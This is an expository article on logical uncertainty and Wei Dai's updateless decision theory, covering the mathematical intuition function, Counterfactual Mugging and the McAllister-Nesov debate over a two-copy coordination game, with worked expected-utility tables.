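# Logical uncertainty and mathematical intuition as a probability measure over the outcomes of a decision procedure

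## Uncertainty about what a program will output

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that proof or computation alone would settle, such as a distant digit of pi or the output of a program that nobody has run. It is a topic in logic and the philosophy of probability. It is also central to the theory of rational choice that Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where an agent treats its own decision as the output of a program and uses a "mathematical intuition" to judge what would follow from each output.

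Suppose a programmer writes a short program that computes for a week and then prints either 0 or 1. The program reads no input and uses no random numbers, so every run prints the same digit. On the day she starts it, someone offers her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 1. She understands every line of the code but cannot tell which digit it will print. To decide whether to buy the ticket, she has to judge, before the program finishes, how likely it is to print 1.

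The program's output is a logical fact, a truth that follows from definitions by proof or computation alone. The programmer's uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty because it comes from the limits of her reasoning, not from a lack of observations. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives a similar definition, in which a logically uncertain reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

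### Coins, digits and lost amnesiacs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates logical from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. If the computer's input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, because the observer has to look to find out how the coin fell. The uncertainty is logical if the computer instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, since the observer could find the answer in a closed room with enough paper. People usually have both kinds of uncertainty at once. A weather forecaster, for example, may lack measurements from the sea and also lack the time to run the model on the measurements that did come in.

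Observation can also end logical uncertainty. The programmer can wait a week and read the printout. Her uncertainty is still logical, because thought alone would have been enough to end it.

A person can also be unsure of where or who he is in the world. This is called indexical uncertainty, after indexicals, which are words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference changes with the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. David Lewis imagined a purer case, in which two gods know every true proposition about their world. They know that one of them throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts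 from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

No calculation would help Lewis's gods, and their alternatives also differ in kind from the programmer's. Both gods exist, and each is wondering which one he is. Only one of the programmer's two alternatives is consistent, because the other contradicts the source code she has.

### Probability and expected utility

A probability measure over a finite set of possibilities gives each possibility a number, zero or greater, in such a way that all the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a broader claim is the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which the claim holds. Take an urn with five red and five white balls, and draw two without putting the first one back. There are four possible sequences of colours:

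| First ball | Second ball | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 2/9 |
| red | white | 5/18 |
| white | red | 5/18 |
| white | white | 2/9 |

The first ball is red in the top two rows, so the probability of a red first ball is 2/9 + 5/18 = 1/2.

Conditional probability is the probability of one claim, supposing that another is true. It is usually defined as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If the first ball drawn is red, the probability that the second is also red is (2/9) / (1/2) = 4/9. A direct count gives the same answer, because four of the nine balls left in the urn are red. The formula is undefined when P(B) is zero, because it would require dividing by zero.

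Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the programmer gives probability 1/2 to the digit 1, and her utility is her gain in cents, then buying the ticket has expected utility ½ × 60 + ½ × (−40) = 10. Refusing has expected utility 0, so she buys. At a probability of 0.3, buying has expected utility −10, so she should refuse. The two options have equal expected utility at 0.4, so to choose between them she needs to know at least whether her probability is above or below 0.4.

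Dai assumed that an agent should weigh mathematical possibilities the way it weighs draws from an urn, though this is not obvious. He called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder until somebody solves the problem of mathematical uncertainty.

### Logical omniscience

If the programmer strictly applies the ordinary rules of probability, she cannot say 1/2. Under one of these rules, if A implies B, the probability of A is no greater than the probability of B. In elementary logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so any statement implies every true statement. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfectly rational believer must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

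The programmer is in the same position. The rules require her to give probability 1 today to whichever result her program will print, even though the run won't end for another week. Her probability of 1/2 therefore breaks the rules whether the program prints 1 or 0.

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

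Describing beliefs by possible worlds leads to the same difficulty in another form. On that approach, which Lewis used for his two gods, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world. If "the program prints 1" is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it is the same set as "1 + 1 = 2". The approach therefore can't describe someone who knows that 1 + 1 = 2 but doesn't know what the program prints.

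No bounded reasoner is logically omniscient. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, attributes this to limited space. The tree of logical implications outgrows any container, so any computable set of beliefs about logic leaves something out. Time is also an obstacle. The programmer has room to store a single digit but lacks the week it takes to compute it.

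One remedy is to require that A be no more probable than B only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues mention proposals along these lines by Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014. They object that this does not tell the reasoner what probabilities to assign before she has the proof, which is when she needs them.

Some probability assignments are plainly bad even for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. Suppose a program called prg may output 0 or 1 on the input 7, and a reasoner who has not run it gives each result a probability of 70%, though she knows that they exclude each other. At those odds she would pay 70 cents each for two $1 tickets, one on each result, spending $1.40 on a pair that can pay at most $1. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner with no way to predict a far-off digit of pi should give about a 10% probability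 that it is a 7, in line with how often similar claims turn out true. All reasoning short of omniscience violates the standard rules, so they provide no way to distinguish better reasoning from worse.

### An agent as a program inside a larger program

Dai starts from an agent that is uncertain about its own output rather than another program's. The agent is an algorithm with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y, which is its decision. The agent has access to S, but it cannot find its decision just by running S, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

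Like the agent, each possible world is represented by a program. This world program contains the agent's algorithm or something that depends on it. In the simplest case, the world program calls S as a subroutine, passes it X, and continues after S returns Y. Someone who knows the rest of the code can then trace how the run would continue after each possible output. An agent that does not know which program describes its world can keep a list of candidates and consider how its output would affect each of them.

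A world program often depends on S without calling it. It might instead call another program S′ that always returns the same output as S, such as a copy of the agent in a different programming language, or a program that returns only the first bit of S's output. In both cases, the decision of S bears on how the world program runs through a mathematical relation between two computations. The agent may suspect such a relation but be unable to prove it. Dai concludes that an agent cannot in general be certain of the consequences of its choices, because it is not logically omniscient.

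The programmer's bet fits into a world program of three lines, in which `slow()` is the program that takes a week:

```
def P():
    y = S("ticket offered")
    return (100 * slow() - 40) if y == "buy" else 0
```

The first line names the world program P. The second calls the agent's algorithm with the input "ticket offered" and stores the output. The third returns the agent's gain in cents. An execution history is a description of one way a world program might run, and P has three of them:

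- S returns "buy", `slow()` returns 1, and P returns 60.
- S returns "buy", `slow()` returns 0, and P returns −40.
- S returns "refuse", and P returns 0 without ever running `slow()`.

P "might" produce each of these histories only as far as the agent knows. Nothing in P is random, and the source code allows exactly one of them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a short formal restatement of Dai's idea, counts a history as an execution history if the program might produce it "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". The list therefore reflects what the agent has not worked out, namely `slow()`, which needs a week, and S("ticket offered"), which it is now computing.

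P also takes no argument. It is a constant program, so its output is as fixed as a digit of pi. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) addresses how an agent could influence such an output. P lacks the explicit variable that a controller sets in textbook control problems, so the agent has to discover from the code that P's output depends on the agent's own output.

An agent may also choose a whole policy, which maps every input it might receive to the output it would return. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are four policies. Updateless choice means choosing the policy that is best by a fixed prior (the probabilities the agent starts with), without first conditioning that prior on what the agent has observed. The better-known decision theories instead choose the best action by the beliefs an agent holds after observing, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision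 Theory* on the forum LessWrong explains. The two methods frequently agree. When Dai has an agent predict the colours of balls drawn from the urn, the best policy is to announce 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 for the second after a red one, which are the same answers conditioning gives. The methods disagree in Counterfactual Mugging. In Dai's version, an agent with $100 faces a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent may give up the $100 for nothing. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and conditions on it compares $0 with $100 and refuses. An updateless agent pays, because if the predictor never errs, a policy of paying on heads leaves it with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050 by the prior, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

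The agent can easily assign probabilities in the three-line program. If it supposes that S returns "buy" and considers `slow()` equally likely to print 1 or 0, it gives probability one half to each of the histories that end in 60 and −40. If it supposes that S returns "refuse", it gives the remaining history probability 1. Larger world programs are harder because they contain predictors, copies of the agent and long computations whose relation to S nobody has worked out. Even in the small program, S is deterministic, so one of the two suppositions about its output is mathematically false. For each output it could return, the agent needs probabilities for the ways the world program might run. Dai left these to a subroutine that he did not specify, and described the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem.

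## The mathematical intuition function in updateless decision theory

Dai's algorithm compares the expected utilities of all the outputs it could return. It gets the probabilities from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai left unspecified. McAllister later wrote this subroutine as a function, M.

### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, programmers build an agent with a list of the world programs it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function U. U gives a number to every vector of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a history of P1, E2 is a history of P2, and so on. Each vector therefore describes one way for all the world programs to run.

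When the agent receives an input X, it takes four steps:

1. It examines the source code of the programs on its list to find out how their runs depend on what it returns for X.
2. For each possible output Y, it uses its mathematical intuition to give every vector a probability, on the supposition that it returns Y.
3. It combines these probabilities with U to get the expected utility of each Y.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

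Dai described a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real agent to find the best output in a cleverer way. Steps 2 and 3 contain his two placeholders, the unspecified subroutine and the use of expected utility for logical uncertainty. The utility function poses another open problem. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, so someone has to translate preferences about physical things into preferences about how a program runs, and he had no method for doing this faithfully.

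Many agents would not need a utility function on whole vectors. If an agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, it can give each program a weight, score each program's history separately, and add up the weighted scores. Other preferences cannot be expressed as such a sum. Suppose an agent has two world programs, P1 and P2, and wants only that a certain book survive in at least one of them. Its utility is 1 if the book survives in either program and 0 otherwise. Saving the book in P1 alone or in P2 alone adds 1, so a sum of separate scores would give 2 for saving it in both, but the agent's utility would still be 1.

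The agent does not update on X. Suppose P3 never calls S with input X and does not depend on S(X) in any other way. The agent's output then doesn't change the probabilities of the different ways P3 could run. If the agent scores its programs separately, P3 adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, and the agent can ignore it. Dai points out that the agent therefore doesn't need to set the probability of such programs to zero and rescale the others, as it would in ordinary conditioning.

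Ignoring P3 has the same effect as conditioning it away. But conditioning can lead to a different choice from not conditioning when a program never calls S with input X but still depends on what S would return for X. The commenter AlephNeil gave figures for such a case, Parfit's Hitchhiker, in the discussion of *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). A driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he foresees that the traveller will pay him in town. Being left in the desert has utility 0, being rescued has utility 10, and paying lowers utility by 1. A traveller who conditions on having reached town compares 9 for paying with 10 for refusing, and refuses. A traveller who does not condition compares 9 for paying with 0 for refusing, and pays.

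AlephNeil reduced the theory to one instruction, to choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility, and thought it could be explained without logical uncertainty. That works for AlephNeil's examples because they are tree diagrams in which the driver's move depends on the traveller's strategy by stipulation. Dai's agent instead has the driver's source code, or some knowledge of it, and must judge whether the driver's move depends on the agent's own output.

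### M as a function

McAllister turned the subroutine into a function with three arguments. It takes an input X, an output Y and a vector of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. Its value M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pi would run as Ei describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. McAllister required M never to be negative and, for each choice of X and Y, to add up to 1 over all the vectors:

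Σ M(X, Y, E) = 1

The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then a sum over the same vectors, and the algorithm returns the Y for which it is largest:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

For the programmer's ticket there is a single world program, so each vector contains one history. If the agent thinks the slow program equally likely to print 1 or 0, M has these values:

| Supposed output | Buys, gains 60 | Buys, loses 40 | Refuses, gains 0 | Expected utility |
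|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 10 |
| "refuse" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities in each row add up to 1. The table doesn't give the probability that the agent will buy. M supplies a separate distribution for each supposed output, so the agent avoids the division by that output's probability in the usual formula for conditional probability. It can therefore evaluate even an output that it is certain not to return.

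McAllister's conditions on M are very weak. If the "buy" row gave probability 1 to losing 40 cents, it would still add up to 1, and the agent would refuse the ticket. The row could even give probability 1 to the history in which the agent refuses, although that history contradicts the supposition that it buys. The definition also doesn't specify how much information M has about the world programs. McAllister believed that Dai generally supposed M to have complete access to their source code, but the formalism requires only enough information to form probabilities.

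M has to take whole vectors because an agent may care which runs of different programs occur together. Suppose that, for some output, the book survives with probability 1/2 in each of the two worlds. If it survives either in both or in neither, the expected utility is 1/2. If it always survives in exactly one, the expected utility is 1. Each program's individual probabilities are the same in both cases, so only the joint probabilities can distinguish them.

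In 2010 Dai revised the algorithm because of a game in which two copies of the agent must give different answers to do well. The revised version chooses a whole policy f instead of a single output. M now has two arguments, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of a policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

This formula does not include the input, so the algorithm can find the best policy before it receives any input. It then only has to look up the output that the policy assigns to the input it gets. But the search is much longer. With ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies. If the input is a string of ten bits, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits.

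Nesov doubted that a mapping from inputs to outputs could represent every strategy, because an agent's output may affect its next input. He granted that a mapping can represent such a strategy if each input contains the agent's entire memory, as Dai's inputs do. For example, the input of a chess-playing agent at move 20 includes the first 19 moves, so the mapping has a separate entry for every way the game could have gone.

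### Counterfactual mugging in numbers

Dai's first example was Counterfactual Mugging, which he wrote as a program that takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. A version with the same payoffs is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
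    return balance
```

The function `predict` examines the agent's code and returns a forecast of what S does on the input "heads". Dai's agent weights the runs P("heads") and P("tails") equally, and its utility for each run is the final balance.

Suppose the agent receives the input "heads". The run P("tails") never calls S with that input, but it calls `predict`, whose result may depend on what S returns for "heads". The agent therefore cannot ignore P("tails"), even though the coin has landed heads.

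If the agent pays, it ends the heads run with $0. If it refuses, it ends that run with $100. The code makes this plain, so M can treat it as certain. The tails run ends with $10,100 if `predict` returns "pay" and with $100 otherwise. Let p be the probability M gives to a forecast of "pay" on the supposition that the agent pays, and let q be the probability it gives to the same forecast on the supposition that the agent refuses. There are four vectors to consider:

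| Heads run | Forecast in tails run | Utility | Probability if it pays | Probability if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends with 0 | "pay" | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 | p | 0 |
| ends with 0 | "refuse" | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50 | 1 − p | 0 |
| ends with 100 | "pay" | ½ × 100 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,100 | 0 | q |
| ends with 100 | "refuse" | ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100 | 0 | 1 − q |

The expected utilities are

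EU(pay) = 5,050p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 5,000p

EU(refuse) = 5,100q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 5,000q

Paying is better when 50 + 5,000p > 100 + 5,000q, so the agent should pay exactly when p − q > 0.01. Dai stated this condition in words, requiring that paying make the favourable forecast more likely by a "sufficiently large margin".

The best choice depends only on the difference between p and q. An agent that is almost sure of a favourable forecast should still refuse if its choice hardly affects the forecast. With p = 0.995 and q = 0.99, paying has expected utility 5,025 and refusing has 5,050. An agent that expects an unfavourable forecast may do better to pay. With p = 0.02 and q = 0, paying has expected utility 150 and refusing has 100. If the forecast is right with the same probability r whichever output the agent supposes, then p = r and q = 1 − r, and paying is better whenever r is above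 0.505.

The program specifies the payoffs, the utility function specifies the weights of one half, and once M supplies p and q, only arithmetic remains. Two agents with the same program and preferences will act differently if one has p − q = 0.02 and the other has p − q = 0.005. To find p and q, the agent has to study the code of `predict`, which Dai did not write out. If `predict` simply runs S on the input "heads", the agent can trace the code and conclude that p = 1 and q = 0. If `predict` ignores S and always returns "pay", then p and q are both 1, and the agent should refuse. Most ways of forecasting a program fall between these two, and for them the algorithm needs a mathematical intuition that Dai did not supply.

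### The weight of a world and the probability of a history

The factor of one half for each result of the toss is part of the utility function and stays the same whatever the agent returns. The probabilities p and q come from M and may differ because each depends on a different supposed output.

Changing the weight on heads shows how the two kinds of number combine. If the heads run has weight w, paying costs 100w in expected utility and gains 10,000(1 − w)(p − q). Paying is then better when

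p − q > w / (100(1 − w))

At w = 0.5 the threshold is 0.01, as before, and at w = 0.9 it is 0.09. At w = 0.99 it is 0.99, so the agent should pay only if the predictor is nearly perfect. When w is above 100/101, the threshold is greater than 1, so the agent should refuse however good the predictor is.

McAllister and Nesov argued about these two kinds of weight in 2010. In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister began with the claim that an updateless agent always cares about all possible worlds according to how probable they seemed to its builders when they wrote its code. Nesov objected that this left out the probabilities that mathematical intuition has to estimate, which depend on the agent's decision. He also pointed out that Dai had spoken of weights on world-histories, not worlds.

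McAllister conceded that he had misread Dai's notation and had at one point taken the entries E1, E2 and so on for probabilities. He then located the weights of worlds in the utility function and added a footnote that limited his post to agents whose utility function has the form

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = Σ pr(Pi) × ui(Ei)

Here pr(Pi) is the fixed weight of the program Pi, and ui assigns a utility to each of its histories. The agent that wants a book to survive somewhere has no utility function of this form, so the footnote excludes it. Nesov accepted the corrected account and said that a list of several world programs represents uncertainty about observations and about where one is, while the different ways one program might run represent logical uncertainty about that program. The weights pr(Pi) are therefore separate from the probabilities that M supplies.

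The two men agreed on this division, but a problem can still be written down in more than one way. Suppose an agent cannot remember whether a line of its world program awards $100 or $1,000. McAllister suggested that M could also cover this kind of incomplete knowledge, though he admitted that "mathematical" would then be a less suitable name. Nesov preferred to list every complete program that fits the agent's knowledge, so this agent would list two programs and weight them in its utility function. If both methods use the same weights, they give the same expected utilities.

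An agent that knows the whole program can't represent its uncertainty by listing several possible programs. For example, if a distant digit of pi determines how a coin in the program lands, there is only one program to list, so the probability of one half for heads has to come from the mathematical intuition function, M.

### Probabilities as degrees of caring

After the coin lands heads, the agent in Dai's example knows the result, but its calculation still gives the tails run a weight of one half. That weight cannot be the agent's present degree of belief that the coin landed tails. McAllister proposed treating it as part of a fixed formula for judging acts. On his view, the agent pays because the formula ranks paying as the right act, and the weights no longer express any belief. One commenter replied that any agent could be described this way, so the description does not help anyone understand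 updateless agents in particular.

Dai had already offered another answer in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He considered four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds:

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one the believer is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
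- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai thought all four had a problem with arbitrariness. An agent's weights before it has observed anything should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. His example was a distribution that treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, when it reads a random input. Different universal Turing machines give different probabilities, so anyone who adopts the distribution has to pick a machine without any evidence. Dai argued that we could trust evolution to have supplied the missing information through our genes only if it approximated learning from evidence, which would itself require a starting distribution.

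Dai leaned towards interpreting probabilities as measures of how much an agent cares about each world, because people already accept that preferences can be arbitrary. He also noted that probabilities get multiplied by utilities anyway. If an agent halves the weight of a world and doubles the utility of everything that could happen there, all its expected utilities stay the same, so its choices are not enough to determine the weight and the utilities separately.

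A commenter objected that this would permit wishful thinking. If no fact determines which world is real, an agent could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out as it likes. One reply was that people do not care only about such worlds, and that an agent has no more reason to change its weights for comfort than to change its utility function so that everything has infinite utility. The discussion also produced a test of whether someone already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. They probably do if they would still not put all their money into lottery tickets after being given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. The objector thought this was a good point but was not fully persuaded. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence about the kind of world he lived in.

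The later essay *Probabilities are not the right concept* builds on work by Dai and others. It examines several definitions of probability, concludes that they do not really work, and looks for a replacement.

The idea that probabilities measure caring suits the weights of worlds much better than it suits M. In Counterfactual Mugging, the weight w on heads could express how much the agent cares about the heads run, and an agent with an unusual w need not be mistaken. But the probabilities p and q concern the code of `predict`. If that code simply runs S, an agent that sets p equal to q has misunderstood the program, whatever the agent cares about. Dai's proposal also assumes that all the worlds in question are possible and real, but M must assign probabilities to histories that may contradict the source code, and these are possible only as far as the agent knows. A commenter on Dai's post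 similarly observed that many things seem possible to people only because they are not logically omniscient.

### Finite descriptions of infinite runs

Dai and McAllister both wrote as if execution histories were objects that an agent could list, score and add up. Nesov pointed out that a program is a finite text, while its execution history can be infinite. Take a world program that never stops:

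```
def Q():
    while True:
        print(S("start"))
```

If S returns either 0 or 1, Q prints that digit forever. No agent could store the complete printout, so it needs a finite description of it. Nesov's suggestion was to treat the program as a set of axioms, which are statements taken as starting points for proofs, and to treat each history as another set of axioms about the program's behaviour. For Q, one axiom is enough: "for every n, the nth digit printed is S("start")". Three of the possible histories are:

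- For every n, the nth digit printed is 1.
- For every n, the nth digit printed is 0.
- The first million digits printed are 1, and all later digits are 0.

If the agent adds the supposition that S("start") = 1 to the axiom for Q, it can prove the first of these histories and refute the other two. M can then assign them probabilities 1, 0 and 0. For a more complicated program, the agent may find no proof either way, so M has to estimate how plausible it is that the program and the history are equivalent given the supposition. Nesov later interpreted M as the probability of an implication between the two.

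Finite descriptions also make it easier to assign probabilities. They can be listed, for instance from shortest to longest, so M can give each one a positive probability, with a total of 1. M could not do this for infinite sequences of digits, because there are too many of them to put in a list, even an endless one.

Dai had taken a similar approach in his most general example, which is based on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent for that setting would have preferences over all of mathematics. Dai suggested that its utility function could apply to combinations of sentences in a formal set theory instead of execution histories. The agent would then try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

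Finite descriptions do not guarantee that the sums in McAllister's formulas exist. If M gives probability 1/2 to a history with utility 2, 1/4 to one with utility 4, 1/8 to one with utility 8, and so on, every term in the sum is 1 and the total grows without limit. There may also be no best output. If an agent can return any whole number and its utility is the number it returns, a larger number would always have been better. McAllister thought a complete description of the theory would have to deal with such cases. Nesov answered that the algorithm defines what makes a decision optimal and does not specify how to compute one. He thought a real agent can almost always find a finite approximation that improves with more computing resources.

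Using axioms also makes McAllister's requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 harder to apply. The requirement makes sense only if exactly one of the listed histories can hold. "The first digit printed is 1" and "every digit printed is 1" can both be true of the same run, so a list containing both would count that run twice. The agent therefore needs descriptions that exclude each other and together cover every case. Whether two sets of axioms exclude each other is a logical question, which the agent may be unable to answer.

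## Which intuition functions are acceptable: a game between two copies

Dai's original algorithm, which he later named UDT1, picks the best output for the single input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent built this way would also follow the best policy. An algorithm's outputs on different inputs can depend on each other because of what the algorithm computes, even when the runs have no causal contact. Dai called this dependence logical correlation, a term he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and expected it to coordinate the separate choices. In 2010 he found a small game that seemed to be a counterexample.

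### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's story, someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they choose different options, each receives $10. If they choose the same option, they receive nothing. Both copies care about the total, so one world program can represent the game:

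```
def P():
    first = S(1)
    second = S(2)
    return 20 if first != second else 0
```

P has four possible histories, which McAllister labelled with letters:

| History | Run 1 returns | Run 2 returns | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | 0 |
| F | A | B | 20 |
| G | B | A | 20 |
| H | B | B | 0 |

Suppose the algorithm is running on input 1. To compare A with B, it has to judge what each would imply about the output of run 2. Dai considered two possibilities and argued that whichever one holds for A must also hold for B, because the game treats the two options alike. If run 2 would return the same option as run 1, the copies match and get nothing. If run 2 would return the opposite option, A and B both seem to be worth 20, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer either. It could break the tie by taking the first option in the alphabet, but both copies contain the same rule,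 so both would return A and get nothing.

Dai's remedy was UDT1.1, the revised algorithm that chooses a whole policy. Each of the four policies leads to one of the four histories, so their expected utilities are 0, 20, 20 and 0. The policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" still tie. But both copies now do the same calculation, whichever number they have received, so they both break the tie alphabetically and choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

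Choosing outputs one at a time would be enough if the payoff were the sum of an amount that depended only on run 1 and an amount that depended only on run 2. Each run could then maximise its own amount and ignore the other run. The utilities of AA and BB would also add up to the same total as those of AB and BA. In Dai's game the two totals are 0 and 40, so the value of returning A depends entirely on what the other run returns.

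Nesov rejected Dai's appeal to symmetry. S is a fixed program, so one of the suppositions S(1) = A and S(1) = B is false, and anything follows from a false supposition. The agent therefore can't infer "S(1) = B implies S(2) = A" from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = B". It has only probabilities for such implications, and Nesov saw no need for these to be symmetric. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov pointed out that the inputs, 1 and 2, are different. What an agent can prove with limited resources depends on details of its implementation, so the asymmetry could lie inside the mathematical intuition.

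### McAllister's table and the charge of cheating

McAllister tried to show that UDT1 could win the game without switching to policies. With two inputs, two outputs and four histories, M has sixteen values. He chose these:

| Supposition | E (AA) | F (AB) | G (BA) | H (BB) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 returns A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Run 1 returns B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
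| Run 2 returns A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 returns B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On input 1, the algorithm calculates an expected payoff of 20 for A and 0 for B, so it returns A. On input 2, it calculates 0 for A and 20 for B, so it returns B. The result is history F, with a payoff of 20.

McAllister's formal definition requires each row to add up to 1. For this game he added a minimal standard, that M should give probability 0 to any history that contradicts the supposed output. For example, M(1, B, E) must be 0 because run 1 returns A in history E. The standard sets eight of the sixteen values to 0. His first draft broke it by giving H probability 1 on the supposition that run 2 returns A, although run 2 returns B in H. The error didn't change the agent's choices, because E and H are both worth 0, so an agent can win even with an M that breaks the standard.

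McAllister thought the corrected table made sense for reasons other than the fact that it wins. If someone forced run 1 to return B and changed nothing else, run 2 would still return B, so the history would be H, which is what M gives in the second row.

Nesov called this "cheating" because, in his view, McAllister had picked the outputs he wanted and then written down probabilities that would produce them. The same method can produce an agent that makes the best choice in any situation, or the worst. For example, an agent loses Dai's game if the first two rows of the table stay the same and the other two are changed so that one gives probability 1 to G and the other gives probability 1 to H. On input 2, the expected payoff is then 20 for A and 0 for B, so both runs return A and the actual payoff is 0. This table also meets McAllister's minimal standard, and each of its rows adds up to 1.

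McAllister answered that he was offering only an existence proof. Dai had not explained where M comes from, so an agent with this M is still a UDT1 agent, and it wins. Nesov replied that leaving the structure of an unexplained thing open is different from giving it an arbitrary structure. The existence proof shows only that the UDT1 formalism does not rule out success, but it gives no reason to expect a UDT1 agent to have that M.

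### Three conditions on M

McAllister then looked for conditions that would lead to a winning table without mentioning which outputs win. He proposed three, in addition to the minimal standard:

- **Binary.** Every value of M is 0 or 1, so the agent is certain which history would follow from each output.
- **Accuracy.** The agent really gets the utility that it expects from the output it returns.
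- **Counterfactual accuracy.** Take the outputs that the algorithm really returns on all its inputs. Suppose someone interfered surgically to change its output on one input, without changing its outputs on the others. M must give probability 1 to the history that would result.

The minimal standard leaves two possible histories in each row, so there are 2^4 = 16 binary tables. McAllister worked through every case by filling in the entries one by one. A shorter method is to check, for each of the four histories, whether a table that meets the conditions could produce it.

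Suppose the outcome is F, so run 1 returns A and run 2 returns B. Changing run 1 alone would give BB, so M(1, B, H) = 1. Changing run 2 alone would give AA, so M(2, A, E) = 1. The other two rows cover the outputs the runs actually return. Accuracy requires an expected utility of 20 in both, and F is the only history with that utility that fits either row. The completed table is the one McAllister started with, and it produces F, as required.

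If the outcome is G, the same steps give a second table, in which run 1 returns B and run 2 returns A.

Suppose instead that the outcome is E, so both runs return A and the payoff is 0. Accuracy requires the expected payoff of returning A on input 1 to be 0. Changing only run 1's output would give BA, which is worth 20, so counterfactual accuracy requires the expected payoff of returning B on input 1 to be 20. The algorithm would then return B on input 1, which contradicts E, so no table that meets the conditions can produce E. The same argument rules out H, with A and B exchanged.

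Exactly two tables survive, and both win:

| Supposition | Table that leads to F | Table that leads to G |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 returns A | F, worth 20 | E, worth 0 |
| Run 1 returns B | H, worth 0 | G, worth 20 |
| Run 2 returns A | E, worth 0 | G, worth 20 |
| Run 2 returns B | F, worth 20 | H, worth 0 |

Whatever the agent supposes about run 1, run 2 returns B in the table that leads to F and A in the table that leads to G. The conditions therefore exclude both answers that Dai considered, since each made run 2's output vary with run 1's. McAllister's agent wins by treating the other run as fixed, without using any logical correlation between the two.

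### A game with an inferior solution

A change to the payoffs exposes a weakness in the conditions. The following game and its calculation are original and do not come from the 2010 discussion. The world program again runs S on inputs 1 and 2, but it now pays 20 if both runs return A, 10 if both return B, and 0 if they differ. The agent should plainly return A on both inputs. This table leads it to return B on both:

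| Supposition | History with probability 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 returns A | F (AB) | 0 |
| Run 1 returns B | H (BB) | 10 |
| Run 2 returns A | G (BA) | 0 |
| Run 2 returns B | H (BB) | 10 |

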